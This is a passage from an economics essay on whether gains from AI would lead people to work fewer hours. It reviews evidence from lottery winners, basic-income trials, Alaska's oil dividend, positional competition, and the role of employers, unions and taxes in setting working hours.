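To compare lottery prizes with a regular income, Golosov and colleagues estimated how much of the money households allocated to each year. For every extra dollar of unearned income in a year, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their labour and consumed 60 cents more. Winners from the poorest quarter of households spent most of the money, while those from the richest quarter used more of it to work less.

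The worker in the first model also gives up 50 cents of earnings for each dollar of a small dividend. With the steeper burden, h¹⁰/10, she gives up 10 cents, which is close to the Swedish average over a lifetime. According to Cesarini and colleagues, economists broadly agree that lasting changes in pay have little effect on hours but disagree about whether the income and substitution effects are both small or both large. The Swedish evidence suggests that both are small, while the American evidence suggests that both are large.

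Some of the gap comes from measurement, because the Swedish figures spread the whole prize over a lifetime and count earnings after tax. On a simpler measure, American households earned $2.30 less per year for every $100 they won, while Swedish winners earned 1.1 kronor less per 100 kronor, or about 1.3 including their spouses' earnings. Golosov and colleagues also compared the countries using similar measures and still found clearly smaller effects in Europe. They warn against using one country's estimate in a model of another. We don't know why the countries differ, though institutions may be part of it. Cesarini and colleagues, for example, found no clear effect on retirement and think this is because Sweden's pension system steers most people to stop work at 65.

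### Monthly payments

A monthly payment is closer to the usual idea of a basic income than a lottery prize is. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) analyses the most detailed American trial, by the research organisation OpenResearch. Two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, lived in Texas or Illinois and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

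Recipients worked about 1.4 hours less per week than the other group, were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned about $1,800 less per year. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Household income excluding the payments fell by about 29 cents for every dollar received, which is between the Swedish and American lottery results.

Vivalt and colleagues also used diaries on a phone app to track what people did with the time. More of it went to leisure than to anything else. Recipients did not spend noticeably more time on child care or looking for work, and they did not end up in better jobs. They reported better well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. The trial gives fairly clear evidence that people with low incomes took some of the money as leisure and spent most of the rest.

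In a German trial, payments had a similar effect on hours but no clear effect on employment. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compares 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. All of them lived alone, and none was unemployed at the start. The payments raised household income by between 46% and 110%. Recipients were just as likely to have a job as the comparison group, but they reported working about 1.3 hours less per week, and about 3% moved to part-time work. With only 107 recipients, the shift to part-time work could be due to chance, and the trial cannot rule out a change in employment of up to five percentage points either way.

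*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points on average. This seems to contradict the OpenResearch trial, but many pilots were much smaller. One in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for nine months. Employment rates also don't capture cuts in hours, since someone who goes from 40 hours a week to 35 still has a job.

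### Alaska's dividend and the problem of scale

Lottery winners and trial participants live among people who did not get the money. Alaska, by contrast, has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982 from a state fund built on oil revenue. The payment has usually exceeded $1,000 per person since 1996, and an average family receives about $3,900.

Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so there is no comparison group inside the state. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) therefore compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on employment. The share of Alaskans working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, but they can't tell whether full-time workers cut their hours or people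 without jobs took part-time ones.

Employment may not have fallen because Alaskans spend the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. Jones and Marinescu calculate that if Alaskans responded as Swedish lottery winners do, the share with jobs would have dropped by 1.7 percentage points. Research on other local windfalls suggests that the extra spending would add back about 1 point, leaving a predicted net fall of 0.7 points. Jones and Marinescu's main estimate is a rise of 0.1 points. They find some support for the spending explanation, since industries serving local customers held up better than industries selling to the rest of the country. Alternatively, the dividend may be too small to make anyone leave a job.

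A universal dividend could still reduce work, because the offset depends on where the money and the goods come from. Alaska's fund invests well beyond the state, and Alaskans can spend their dividends on goods made elsewhere. Only the extra local services they buy require more Alaskan workers. A worldwide dividend could not rely on outside producers, so if people wanted to consume more and work less, other people or machines would have to produce more. If AI did most of that work, the extra spending might create few jobs for people, and employment could fall by more than it did in Alaska.

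It is also hard to learn from a temporary payment how people would respond to a permanent one. Golosov and colleagues estimate that a $30,000 prize is worth about $1,000 a year to the average winner if spread over the rest of their life. By that standard, $36,000 over three years hardly changes a young adult's lifetime resources, and someone who planned far ahead would hardly change their hours. Participants in the OpenResearch trial instead spent nearly all of the money as it came. Even so, someone who would leave a job if they had $1,000 a month for life might keep it if they knew the payments would end in three years and they would need the pay again. Other people might treat three years of payments as a rare chance to take a break. A temporary trial could therefore overstate or understate the effect of a permanent payment. The effects on income did grow during the three years, which suggests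 that people were still adjusting.

The amounts in these studies were small compared with what transformative AI might make possible. Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that the response per krona changes with the size of the prize, but even 1 million kronor was about a fifth of the average winner's lifetime resources. None of these studies shows what most people would do with a guaranteed lifetime income as large as their salary.

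When everyone receives a payment, wages, prices and taxes can change too. If many people cut their hours, employers may raise pay to attract them back. If the government funds the payment by taxing wages, people earn less for each hour of work, which discourages work further. In *Income effects on labor supply*, Mankiw (2021) quotes a prediction from an early version of the American lottery study that a universal basic income would have "a large effect on earnings and tax rates". That may be right, but it assumes that a whole country would behave like scattered individual winners. Bernhard and colleagues are more careful, saying that the effects of a large-scale programme are harder to predict than those of their trial.

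### Wages, cheaper goods, dividends and transfers

How much of the gain from AI becomes leisure depends partly on the form in which people receive it. The table below uses the first model to show how large the difference could be. In each row, the worker starts with a 40-hour week, an income of 100 and no unearned income, and her logarithmic preferences make her hours insensitive to pay.

| How the gain arrives | Weekly hours | Income at old prices |
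|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay doubles | 40 | 200 |
| All prices halve | 40 | 200 |
| Pay rises by half, plus a dividend of 50 | 34 | 177 |
| Pay doubles, and a 50% tax on it funds equal payments to all | 28 | 141 |
| Dividend of 100, pay unchanged | 25 | 162 |
| Benefit of 100, cut by 50 cents for each dollar earned | 17 | 121 |

Cheaper goods have the same effect as higher pay, because each hour of work buys more. They also raise the purchasing power of unearned income in the same proportion, so the ratio of unearned income to pay does not change. If AI affected people only by making goods cheaper, we should expect hours to decline slowly, much as they have historically.

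The tax-funded payment shortens the week a lot even though productivity and pay have both doubled. After tax, an hour of work pays the same as it did before the doubling, so the worker receives the whole gain as unearned income. The benefit in the last row shortens the week most because it makes her richer and also halves what she keeps from each hour, and both effects discourage work. A basic income that people keep when they work avoids the second effect, but someone still has to pay for it.

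The numbers in the table depend on a strong income effect, like the one among American lottery winners. With the steeper burden of work, which fits the Swedish results better, the dividend of 100 gives a work week of about 37 hours instead of 25. The pay and dividend rows stay in the same order, but the extra leisure is much smaller.

The effect of a payment on hours also depends on whether it keeps up with pay. In the model, a fixed dividend has less effect as pay rises, because taking an hour off means giving up more pay while the dividend stays the same. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers tying a basic income to total output or the capital stock. A payment that grew in line with pay would keep its effect on hours, and one tied to capital would shorten hours further if capital grew faster than pay.

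Dividends also produce more leisure when more people receive them. Suppose a group of ten workers receives dividends equal to their combined earnings. If they split the money equally, each works about 25 hours. If one of them gets all of it, she works about 4 hours while the other nine still work 40, so the average is more than 36. Who owns the capital would therefore affect both the total amount of leisure and who gets that leisure.

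## Whether people's wants have a limit

As people grow richer, how much time off they take depends on how quickly extra goods become less valuable to them. Keynes's forecast assumed that people's absolute needs have a limit, even if their wish to outdo others does not.

If people wanted a fixed amount of goods and worked only until they had it, doubling productivity would halve their hours, an elasticity of hours to productivity of −1. Productivity has risen 24-fold since 1800, so the world's average worker, who worked about 3,200 hours a year then, would now work about 130. The actual elasticity has been about −0.15. Either people's needs grew almost as fast as their means, or something other than need kept them working.

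Surveys suggest that the needs people feel grow, though not steadily. *Varieties of the rat race* (Behringer, Gonzalez Granda and van Treeck, 2022) reports what American families thought was the smallest income a family of four needed to get along. In 1950 the average answer was 68% of the median income for such a family. By 1980 it had fallen to 53%, and during the 1970s the amount had stopped rising in real terms, much as Keynes would have expected. It then began to climb again, and in recent years it has exceeded 70% of the median.

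### Living at the 1929 standard

Americans could already work far less than fifteen hours a week if they were content with the output of Keynes's day. *Productivity and Keynes's 15-Hour Work Week Prediction for 2030* (Beretta, Bariviera and colleagues, 2024) puts output per American worker at about $23,200 in 1929 and output per hour at $68.70 in 2019, at constant prices. At the 2019 rate, a worker would need about 340 hours a year to match the 1929 figure, or six and a half hours a week. A fifteen-hour week would produce about $53,600 a year, roughly the output per American worker in the early 1960s.

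Hardly anyone chooses the older life, partly because it would lack so much. The economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo argue in Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* (2008) that Keynes foresaw better ways of making things but ignored the new things people would want. Television sets, computers and mobile phones reached ordinary households after his essay. New goods like these keep extra income valuable, because a first television adds much more to a household's comfort than a fourth radio. Becker and Rayo also expect the demand for medical treatment to grow without limit, since people always want longer and healthier lives.

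New goods alone can't explain the 40-hour week, however, because many of them soon become cheap. *Cheap Thrills* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2020) reports that the price of a television, adjusted for inflation and quality, has fallen about 1,000-fold since the 1950s. A month of streaming now costs about as much in real terms as one ticket to a silent film did in 1919. Someone living on a 1960s income could still own a phone and a laptop, but would have more trouble paying for a home and modern health care.

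A reader of the economics blog Econlib suggested in 2023 that fifteen hours' work a week would buy the life of a 1920s English gentleman, without air conditioning or electronics. That is plausible for the life of an average 1920s worker, but not for a gentleman's, because he kept servants, who would expect today's wages.

People also judge what they own by what is around them. The economist Robert Frank, in another chapter of *Revisiting Keynes*, describes an acquaintance who bought a Lexus for its quiet engine and fine interior and, Frank believes, didn't care what his neighbours drove. But even a five-year-old Saab would have amazed anyone in 1935. The buyer's idea of a quiet engine came from other modern cars, so his standard rose even though he wasn't trying to outdo anyone. Becker and Rayo add that people get used to what they have and soon want the next thing. If all three are right,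 much of what Keynes called absolute need also rises with the general standard of living.

Becker and Rayo also report hearing that citizens of the Gulf oil states, who live largely on oil revenue, typically work three or four hours a day. This is hearsay, but if it is true, it weakens their case, because people surrounded by modern products still choose short hours when their income doesn't depend on work. The desire for new goods would then affect working hours less than the pay people lose by taking time off.

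### Whether productivity is still too low

Beretta and colleagues reject the idea that growing wants explain long hours, arguing that Americans still work long weeks because productivity has not risen enough. They read Keynes as promising both a fifteen-hour week and a much higher standard of living. Productivity would have to reach about $180 to $210 an hour in 2030 for output per worker to be six or seven times its 1929 level with each person working 780 hours a year, but they project $79 an hour.

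The calculation is correct, and it shows that Americans can't have today's output on a fifteen-hour week. But it takes the higher output as given, and the question is why people chose that output over time off. At any level of productivity, the same method would show that people can't work less if they insist on keeping everything they now produce. In Beretta and colleagues' own figures, productivity rose almost sevenfold between 1929 and 2019 while hours per worker fell by 24%. About 14% of the growth went to time off, close to the worldwide share since 1800.

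They also use a household survey to argue that consumption has fallen. They estimate that yearly real consumption per adult, adjusted for family size, fell from $5,858 in 1981 to $2,646 in 2011. But they had to estimate most spending before 1999 statistically, and the result conflicts with the national accounts they cite, in which real consumption per person rose from $8,989 in 1947 to $39,955 in 2019. They discount this rise because consumption barely increased as a share of GDP. Since GDP itself grew, consumption grew too, so this evidence doesn't rule out growing wants.

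Their argument is much stronger for people whose pay has not kept up with average productivity. Someone working fifteen hours a week at $15 an hour would earn $11,700 a year, less than the 2019 American poverty threshold of about $13,000. Between 1984 and 2019, real median household income rose by 30%, while the mean rose by 56%. *A reappraisal of Keynes's "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren"* (Holt, 2024) summarises work by the economist Jörg Bibow, who lists six possible reasons why the fifteen-hour week has not arrived, including unmet basic needs caused by inequality. Low-paid workers may therefore need higher pay before they can work shorter hours.

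### Why neighbours can both work too much

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, each choose between a 30-hour and a 40-hour week. The longer week adds goods worth 2 points but takes away free time worth 3, so neither would choose it for the goods alone. But having more goods than the other adds another 2 points, and having fewer subtracts 2. If both work 30 hours, each scores 10.

| | Ben works 30 hours | Ben works 40 hours |
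|---|---|---|
| Ana works 30 hours | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 8, Ben 11 |
| Ana works 40 hours | Ana 11, Ben 8 | Ana 9, Ben 9 |

Ana and Ben each gain a point by working 40 hours instead of 30, whatever the other does. So both work 40 hours and score 9, although they would prefer to both work 30 and score 10. Neither can get there alone, because whoever cuts back first falls behind. They would need an agreement or a law that covered them both.

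Positional goods, in economics, are goods that people value for how they compare with what others have. Higher productivity can give Ana and Ben more of everything else, but it can't put both of them ahead. The result also depends on their comparing possessions more than free time. If having more free time than a neighbour also added 2 points, and having less subtracted 2, the two comparisons would cancel out and Ana and Ben would each work 30 hours.

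The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in the 1890s that people copy the spending of the rich, because strangers can see what someone buys more easily than how much leisure they have. Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, turned this into a model in which people judge their consumption against that of a richer group. In its simplest version,

hours = a + v × (consumption of the rich ÷ own hourly pay)

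where a is how long someone would work without such comparisons and v is the strength of the urge to emulate. If everyone's income doubles, the ratio stays the same and so do hours. If the rich pull away, everyone else works longer. Emulation can therefore keep the week long as a country grows richer, but it lengthens the week further only when inequality rises.

Bowles and Park tested this with data from ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998. They measured inequality by comparing earners at the 90th percentile with those in the middle. After allowing for lasting differences between countries, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in inequality went with 3.4% longer working hours. They estimated that the difference in inequality between the United States and Sweden accounted for 59% of the gap in working hours between the two countries in 1992.

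Unequal pay could also lengthen hours without any emulation, because it makes a promotion worth more. Bowles and Park tried to separate the two explanations by looking at pay gaps between industries, since working late doesn't help anyone get promoted in another industry. Larger gaps between industries also predicted longer hours. That favours emulation, but some other change within countries could have raised both inequality and hours, and Bowles and Park could not find a source of variation in inequality that would settle the question. Behringer and colleagues found a similar link in 18 countries between 1983 and 2019, using more comparable data on hours, but they too say they can't clearly identify the cause. Scandinavia fits the emulation theory poorly, because it combines low inequality with fairly long hours per working-age person. Employers, who often set the hours, may also choose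 even longer ones than status-conscious employees want (Oh, Park and Bowles 2012).

Leisure can confer status too. Veblen called the rich "the leisure class", although he expected spending to overtake leisure as a way of showing wealth. Yet Bowles and Park note that since 1870 working hours have fallen by about half in continental Europe and a third in English-speaking countries, so emulation was clearly too weak to stop the decline. Emulation might even speed up the decline if long holidays became the main sign of success.

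### Costs that productivity does not lower

Some things take as much labour as they ever did. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has risen because they could otherwise leave for other jobs. The economist William Baumol described this mechanism, often called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967.

Suppose a household works 40 hours a week and spends 30 hours' pay on manufactured goods and 10 on child care. Factory productivity then rises tenfold, but each carer can still look after only as many children as before. Pay rises tenfold in both jobs, since carers would otherwise leave for the factories. The manufactured goods now cost 3 hours' pay and the child care still costs 10, so the household can keep its old standard of living by working 13 hours instead of 40. After a hundredfold rise it would need 10.3 hours, and further progress in factories could not bring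 this below 10.

Baumol's mechanism therefore slows the fall in working hours and eventually sets a minimum, but it makes care less affordable only for people whose pay rises more slowly than carers' pay. If carers' pay rises tenfold and a parent's pay only fivefold, child care that used to cost the parent 10 hours' pay now costs 20.

Housing has an extra problem because nobody can make more land in a popular district. Harford (2015), in *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes's vision*, points out that people who want good schools and good jobs nearby compete for a limited number of houses. When everyone's pay rises, buyers can bid prices up along with it. A couple who cut their hours may lose the house to a couple who didn't, just as Ana falls behind if she cuts her hours alone.

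Education combines both problems, because teaching takes people's time and part of a degree's value comes from ranking its holder above other applicants. Behringer and colleagues found that highly educated workers work longer hours where private markets play a larger part in education, while less educated workers do not. One possible explanation is that well-off parents work more to buy their children an advantage.

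### What AI could make cheap

AI can lower the cost of skilled work more easily than the cost of things in fixed supply. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that information, design, analysis and much other mental work will become very cheap, while land, energy and human time will stay limited.

| What people pay for | Why it is expensive | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, legal advice, diagnosis | Takes experts' time | Could make much of it very cheap |
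| Nursing, child care, building | Takes people's time on the spot | Could make it cheap if robots become good enough |
| Homes in popular places | Land is limited | Little, except by making distance matter less |
| A top school or address | Few people can be near the top | Nothing |
| Another person's attention | An hour of it takes an hour of someone's time | Could offer substitutes |

Savings in the first two rows could push up prices in the others. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which AI makes most output cheap and people spend the savings on things in fixed supply, such as land. The owners of those assets then have more to spend on them, which adds to demand. A household could feel unable to work less because its rent had risen, even if almost everything else it buys had become cheaper.

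The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards the "relational sector", his term for goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also predicts that status and human connection will become more expensive relative to what machines can do. How much people would pay for them is uncertain. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that buyers may pay extra for human work, but notes that nobody has yet systematically documented demand for such goods rising because their price is high.

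Demand for human attention would not by itself keep working weeks long. If the average adult bought five hours of one-to-one attention a week, the average adult would have to supply five hours, so filling a 40-hour week this way would require people to buy 40 hours. Competition for rank has no such limit, because there is always someone to overtake. Of the wants that AI can't satisfy, the desire for rank is therefore the most likely to keep people working long hours in a very rich society.

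### When time off gets better

Cheaper goods can also shorten working hours by making free time more enjoyable. Kopytov and colleagues find that recreation prices in the United States have fallen about 0.75% a year relative to other prices since 1900. In data from 42 countries, hours worked per person fell about 0.25 percentage points a year faster where recreation prices fell one percentage point a year faster. If that relationship is causal, halving the price of recreation would cut working hours by about 16%.

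They conclude that cheaper recreation has been about a third as important as the income effect in reducing hours. One earlier estimate for the United States attributes a quarter of the decline in hours between 1900 and 1961 to recreation prices, while another attributes only 7% of the decline between 1900 and 1950 to them. Cheaper recreation may also help explain why leisure has grown most among less educated Americans, whose pay has risen slowly. They spend more of their recreation budget on audio and video products, which have become much cheaper. Better educated people spend more on lessons, club memberships and tickets, which have become more expensive.

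Video games provide a more detailed case. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) uses American time diaries to study men aged 21 to 30. Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, their time on games and other recreational computing rose by 60%, or 2.7 hours a week. Their total free time also rose, so the researchers had to determine whether better games had drawn them away from work or they played more because they were working less.

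Aguiar and colleagues first used differences between American states and industries to estimate how young men normally divide extra free time. When free time rises by 1%, young men's time on recreational computing rises by about 2.5%, so they call it a leisure luxury. The extra free time could explain 22 points of the 60% rise in computing, and they attribute the other 38 points to better technology. They calculate that this improvement reduced young men's working hours by 2.2%, nearly half of the fall recorded in the diaries. They found no such effect for older men and a much smaller one for women.

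The estimate assumes that young men's tastes stayed the same, so it counts any new enthusiasm for games as better technology. It also can't show whether games are habit-forming. Even so, time on all other leisure activities fell while total free time rose, which is hard to explain unless computing became more attractive.

Other pressures make leisure more expensive. Bibow suggests that today's hobbies may cost more than the conversation and contemplation Keynes had in mind. *When the Time Price of Leisure Rises* (Conversable Economist, 2023) describes the economist Staffan Linder's argument that people with higher wages schedule their time more carefully because each hour is worth more. They may prefer an expensive weekend away to a slow month at home. AI would make leisure more attractive if it improved games, films and other cheap entertainment, but it would do less for hobbies that depend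 on travel or scarce places.

### Reasons to keep working

Some people would keep a job even if they already had everything they wanted to buy. Keynes wrote in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that solving the economic problem would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". In *Revisiting Keynes*, the economist Richard Freeman describes workplaces as social settings and notes that 40 to 60% of American workers have dated someone from their office. Harford cites research showing that unemployment makes people far more miserable than the loss of income explains.

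This is good evidence that people value having a job, but weaker evidence that they want to work 40 hours. Freeman observes that when people who can choose their hours stop working, another hour of leisure is worth more to them than another hour of work would be without the pay. They work the last few hours only for the money, though they may enjoy the earlier ones even unpaid. Keynes had already allowed for the desire to work, and proposed the fifteen-hour week to satisfy it. The misery of unemployment may also come from losing a role that others still have. Retired people in Britain don't work either, and they report higher life satisfaction than people of working age.

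AI could change how much people enjoy their jobs. In data from 2013, the jobs that were easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying, so automation seemed likely to remove work that few people would miss. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) repeated the comparison with data from 2023 and found that the pattern had weakened or even reversed. AI could now take over tasks done by teachers, therapists and senior executives, among others. They will have more reason to want a short week if AI leaves them with only the dull parts of their jobs, but they may be happy to keep working long hours if it does those parts for them.

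## Who decides how long people work

In the models so far, workers choose their own hours. In practice, employers set most workers' hours, within limits imposed by law and custom, and many workers would prefer different hours. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) found that more than two-thirds of full-time employees in Germany would rather work less at the same hourly pay. In American surveys, however, people who want more hours outnumber those who want fewer. Past working hours are therefore an uncertain guide to how people would use gains from AI, because those hours also depended on what employers offered and what governments required.

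### Why jobs come with set hours

Employers care how many people they divide work among because some costs are per employee rather than per hour. Suppose an employee produces $30 an hour and costs the firm $200 a week in training, insurance and equipment, however long she works. At 40 hours she produces $1,200, so a firm that just breaks even can pay her $1,000, or $25 an hour. At 20 hours she produces $600 and the firm can pay her only $400, or $20 an hour, so halving her hours cuts her weekly pay by 60%.

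She can also be dissatisfied with the best job on offer. Between 20 and 40 hours, each extra hour adds $30 to what the firm can pay her, so she may well prefer the 40-hour job. But if she is asked in a survey how long she would like to work at $25 an hour, she may answer 35 hours, which no firm could offer at that rate without a loss. If tiredness means she produces little in the last hours of the day, she may instead want more hours than the firm is willing to buy at her average hourly pay.

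In the 1960s, the American economist H. Gregg Lewis explained why a gap between the hours people work and the hours they want is normal even in a competitive market (Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, 2024, *Work Hours Mismatch*). Competition pushes hourly pay towards the average value of a worker's hours, but the length of the week depends on the value of the last hour. The two values are equal only if every hour is equally productive. A gap therefore doesn't prove that anyone is making a mistake.

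People's hours also depend on when their coworkers work. An assembly line needs all its workers at once, and a lawyer who takes Fridays off has to hand her clients to someone else. Employers therefore tend to set one schedule for many people, even when those people would prefer different hours. Danish research that Lachowska and colleagues cite found that tax changes affect hours less in firms where employees work similar hours. AI might make shorter weeks easier to arrange if it kept good records that simplified handovers, but that is only a guess.

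Competition for promotion can make the work week longer than almost anyone wants. Partners in a law firm share its profits, so they want to promote people who will work hard, but they can't observe that trait directly and look at hours instead. Associates who would prefer a shorter week then stay late to pass as hard workers, and the partners have to demand even longer hours to tell the two groups apart. The economist George Akerlof described this "rat race" in 1976. Twenty years later, Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor tested the idea with surveys at law firms and found lawyers working longer than they wanted.

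The economist Claudia Goldin points to jobs in which pay rises faster than hours, often because clients want the same person on call. If a 60-hour week pays $150,000 a year and a 30-hour week in the same profession pays $50,000, someone who halves her hours loses two-thirds of her income. A couple with children then earns most if one parent takes the demanding job and the other takes a flexible one, and the parent with the flexible job is usually the mother. But in American data that Jarosch and colleagues cite, hourly pay rises with the length of the week only up to about 50 hours and then falls, while in Germany it peaks at around 35.

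Competition between firms may add to the pressure. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) proves that under certain conditions every firm will use higher productivity to produce more, even though firms and workers would all be better off if none did. But he assumes that total sales revenue and pay are fixed, so extra output only takes customers from rivals. In the economy as a whole, extra output also makes goods cheaper for workers, which weakens the case that they would be better off without it.

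### Hours worked and hours wanted

The German evidence comes from a large household survey, the Socio-Economic Panel, which asks people how many hours they would choose to work if their income rose or fell with their hours. The question therefore rules out the popular option of working less for the same pay. In 2019, 8,388 full-time employees reported working 42.7 hours a week on average and wanting 37.5. Fewer than one in ten wanted more hours. People who worked 50 hours or more wanted to work at least 10 hours less.

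Jarosch and colleagues value these gaps with a model like the one for the worker who chooses her own hours, in which the burden of work rises with the cube of hours worked. Someone who works 42.7 hours but wants 37.5 would accept the 12% pay cut that comes with the shorter week and give up a further 2.5% of her original pay. Someone who works 50 hours but wants 38 would give up a further 11% on top of the matching pay cut. Because the loss grows quickly with the gap, even a crude limit on very long weeks can do a lot of good.

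Jarosch and colleagues then lowered a weekly cap on hours in their model, one hour at a time, from Germany's legal limit of 48. A tighter cap helps people who wanted a shorter week and hurts people who didn't. The best cap was 37 hours, which is worth 0.6–1.2% of GDP in their revised estimates. The gain depends partly on whether the cap also limits people who already work more than 48 hours. Well-paid workers benefit most, because they tend to work longest and would pay more for time off.

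These gains exclude the losses to owners of capital, whose machines would stand idle for longer, and to people who depend on taxes from the lost earnings. In the March 2025 version of the paper, those losses outweigh the workers' gains at any cap below 43 hours if an hour of work produces the same as before. If shorter weeks make each hour more productive, the total gain could reach 3.9% of GDP, at a cap of 36 hours.

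The optimistic figure of 3.9% relies on German data on full-time employees, in which a 36-hour week is associated with about 15% higher hourly pay than a 46-hour week. Jarosch and colleagues think the true effect is larger, because more able people tend to work longer. But they calculate hourly pay by dividing monthly take-home pay by reported hours. People with long weeks could therefore appear to earn less per hour even if they were just as productive, because higher earnings are taxed at higher rates and because people may exaggerate their hours. The 3.9% figure deserves much less weight than the estimates that hold productivity constant.

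The wording of the question matters even more. Germany's official Mikrozensus survey asks people whether they would like to reduce their hours "with correspondingly lower earnings", without asking them to imagine they could choose their hours freely. About 90% say they want neither fewer hours nor more.

| Survey | Want fewer hours | Want more hours |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Socio-Economic Panel, 2019 | More than two-thirds | Under 10% |
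| Germany, Mikrozensus, most years | About 5% | About 5% |
| Britain, household panel, 1991–2008 | About 35–40% | Few |
| United States, online survey, 2024 | Just over 20% | Over 40% |

All the surveys except the Mikrozensus cover only full-time employees. Jarosch and colleagues suspect that people answering the Mikrozensus read the question as asking whether they are actually trying to change their hours. That seems likely, but it also means many people who prefer a shorter week in theory aren't doing much to get one.

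Payroll records also support the American survey result. Lachowska and colleagues used records from Washington State, which include hours, and inferred workers' preferences from their moves between employers. An employer ranks highly if it attracts people from other highly ranked employers. Among employers with similar pay, workers favoured those that offered longer hours. The typical mid-career worker would accept an extra hour for about 50–60% of her usual hourly pay, and the average worker would need a 12% raise to be as well off as she would be at an employer offering her ideal hours. The shortage of hours was worst in low-wage firms, especially in shops, restaurants and hotels. The calculation allows for fringe benefits and job security, but employers with long hours may also attract workers for other reasons.

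Some people also want more work in France, which is famous for its short week. Cohen, Ghio and Gilbert (2025), in *Wishing to Work More?*, estimate that they make up 21.2% of all workers and find that they are mostly part-time workers with low incomes. Changing jobs doesn't quickly solve the problem. Roux (2025), in *In Search of Working Time?*, found that most workers who couldn't get the hours they wanted still didn't have them three years later. On average, these workers would have taken a 10.2% cut in hourly pay for a job that offered those hours.

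A single cap on working hours would help many German engineers but not an American shop assistant who can't get enough shifts. Higher productivity could also affect them differently, since the shop assistant may want to spend a raise on bills before she considers time off.

### Taxes, unions and the Atlantic gap

In the early 1970s, Western Europeans worked about as much as Americans. By the early 2000s, working-age Americans averaged 25.1 hours a week, Germans 18.7, the French 18.0 and Italians 16.7, according to *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote, 2005). Later data suggest a smaller gap. *Hours Worked in Europe and the United States* (Bick, Brüggemann and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2019) adjusted surveys from 18 European countries to count hours the same way as American ones, and found that Europeans worked 14% less. Both regions grew richer over these decades,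 so rising income alone can't explain why their hours diverged.

Prescott (2004), in *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?*, attributed most of the difference in working hours to the tax people pay on an extra dollar of earnings. In a newspaper article the same year, *Why Do Americans Work More Than Europeans?*, he admitted he had expected institutions to matter more.

The strength of Prescott's argument depends on how readily people change their hours. In the first model of the worker who chooses her own hours, a 50% tax on pay that funds equal payments to everyone shortens her week from 40 hours to 28. If the burden of work rises more steeply with hours, the same tax shortens it only to about 37. Prescott assumed a large response, but Alesina and colleagues object that studies of individual workers find much smaller responses, especially among men.

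Alesina and colleagues attribute most of the gap in working hours to unions and labour regulation instead. When economic shocks hit European industries in the 1970s, unions in shrinking industries could try to save their members' jobs by shortening everyone's hours. French and German unions campaigned for this with slogans such as "work less, work all". They also demanded higher hourly pay so that weekly incomes wouldn't fall, which made it harder for firms to keep everyone on. Alesina and colleagues conclude that the policies do not seem to have increased employment.

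Unions had campaigned for shorter hours since the nineteenth century. Unlike Ana and Ben, the two competing neighbours, a union could shorten everyone's week at once. Its members also had bargaining power, because they could threaten a strike that would hurt the employer if it refused their terms. The share of the world's growth that went to time off was highest between 1860 and 1980, when the labour movement was strongest. That timing fits a large role for unions but doesn't prove it, because public schooling, pensions and the right to vote also spread in that period.

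Holidays show most clearly that rules affect how long people work. In the early 2000s, Germans had 7.8 weeks of vacation and public holidays a year and Americans had 3.9. Alesina and colleagues calculate that legally required holidays account for 80% of the difference between the United States and Europe in weeks worked per year, and for 30% of the total difference in hours. The American think tank CEPR (2019) compared 21 rich countries and found that only the United States did not require employers to give paid leave.

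A long-standing European taste for leisure is a poor explanation for Europe's shorter hours today, because American workers had shorter hours than French and German ones until the First World War. Europeans' tastes may have changed later because they worked less. A week off is more enjoyable when friends and relatives are off too, so an early difference in holidays could have made Europeans want more of them. Alesina and colleagues think this effect could at most double people's response to a tax or a rule.

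### What the correlations can show

Alesina and colleagues could not separate the effects of taxes, unions and regulation by comparing countries at one date, because countries with high taxes also tend to have strong unions and strict rules. When they followed countries over time, the link between taxes and hours disappeared once they controlled for either unionisation or regulation. Across American states, union membership was associated with differences in holidays and hours at least as large as those associated with tax rates.

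In *Global Working Hours*, Gethin and Saez found much the same with data on far more countries. People aged 20 to 59 work less where labour taxes are high. Controlling for government transfers only partly weakens this link, but controlling for working-time rules and the share of workers in formal jobs (those with contracts and legal protections) eliminates it. They conclude that working time is "a collective negotiation" rather than a matter of personal preference alone.

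That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. Governments can tax wages only when employers report them, so taxes come to affect people partly through the spread of formal jobs. A calculation that holds formal employment constant may therefore remove some of the tax's own effect. Voters who want more free time may also choose longer holidays and the taxes that pay for early retirement. In that case the rules would reflect people's preferences as well as restrict their choices.

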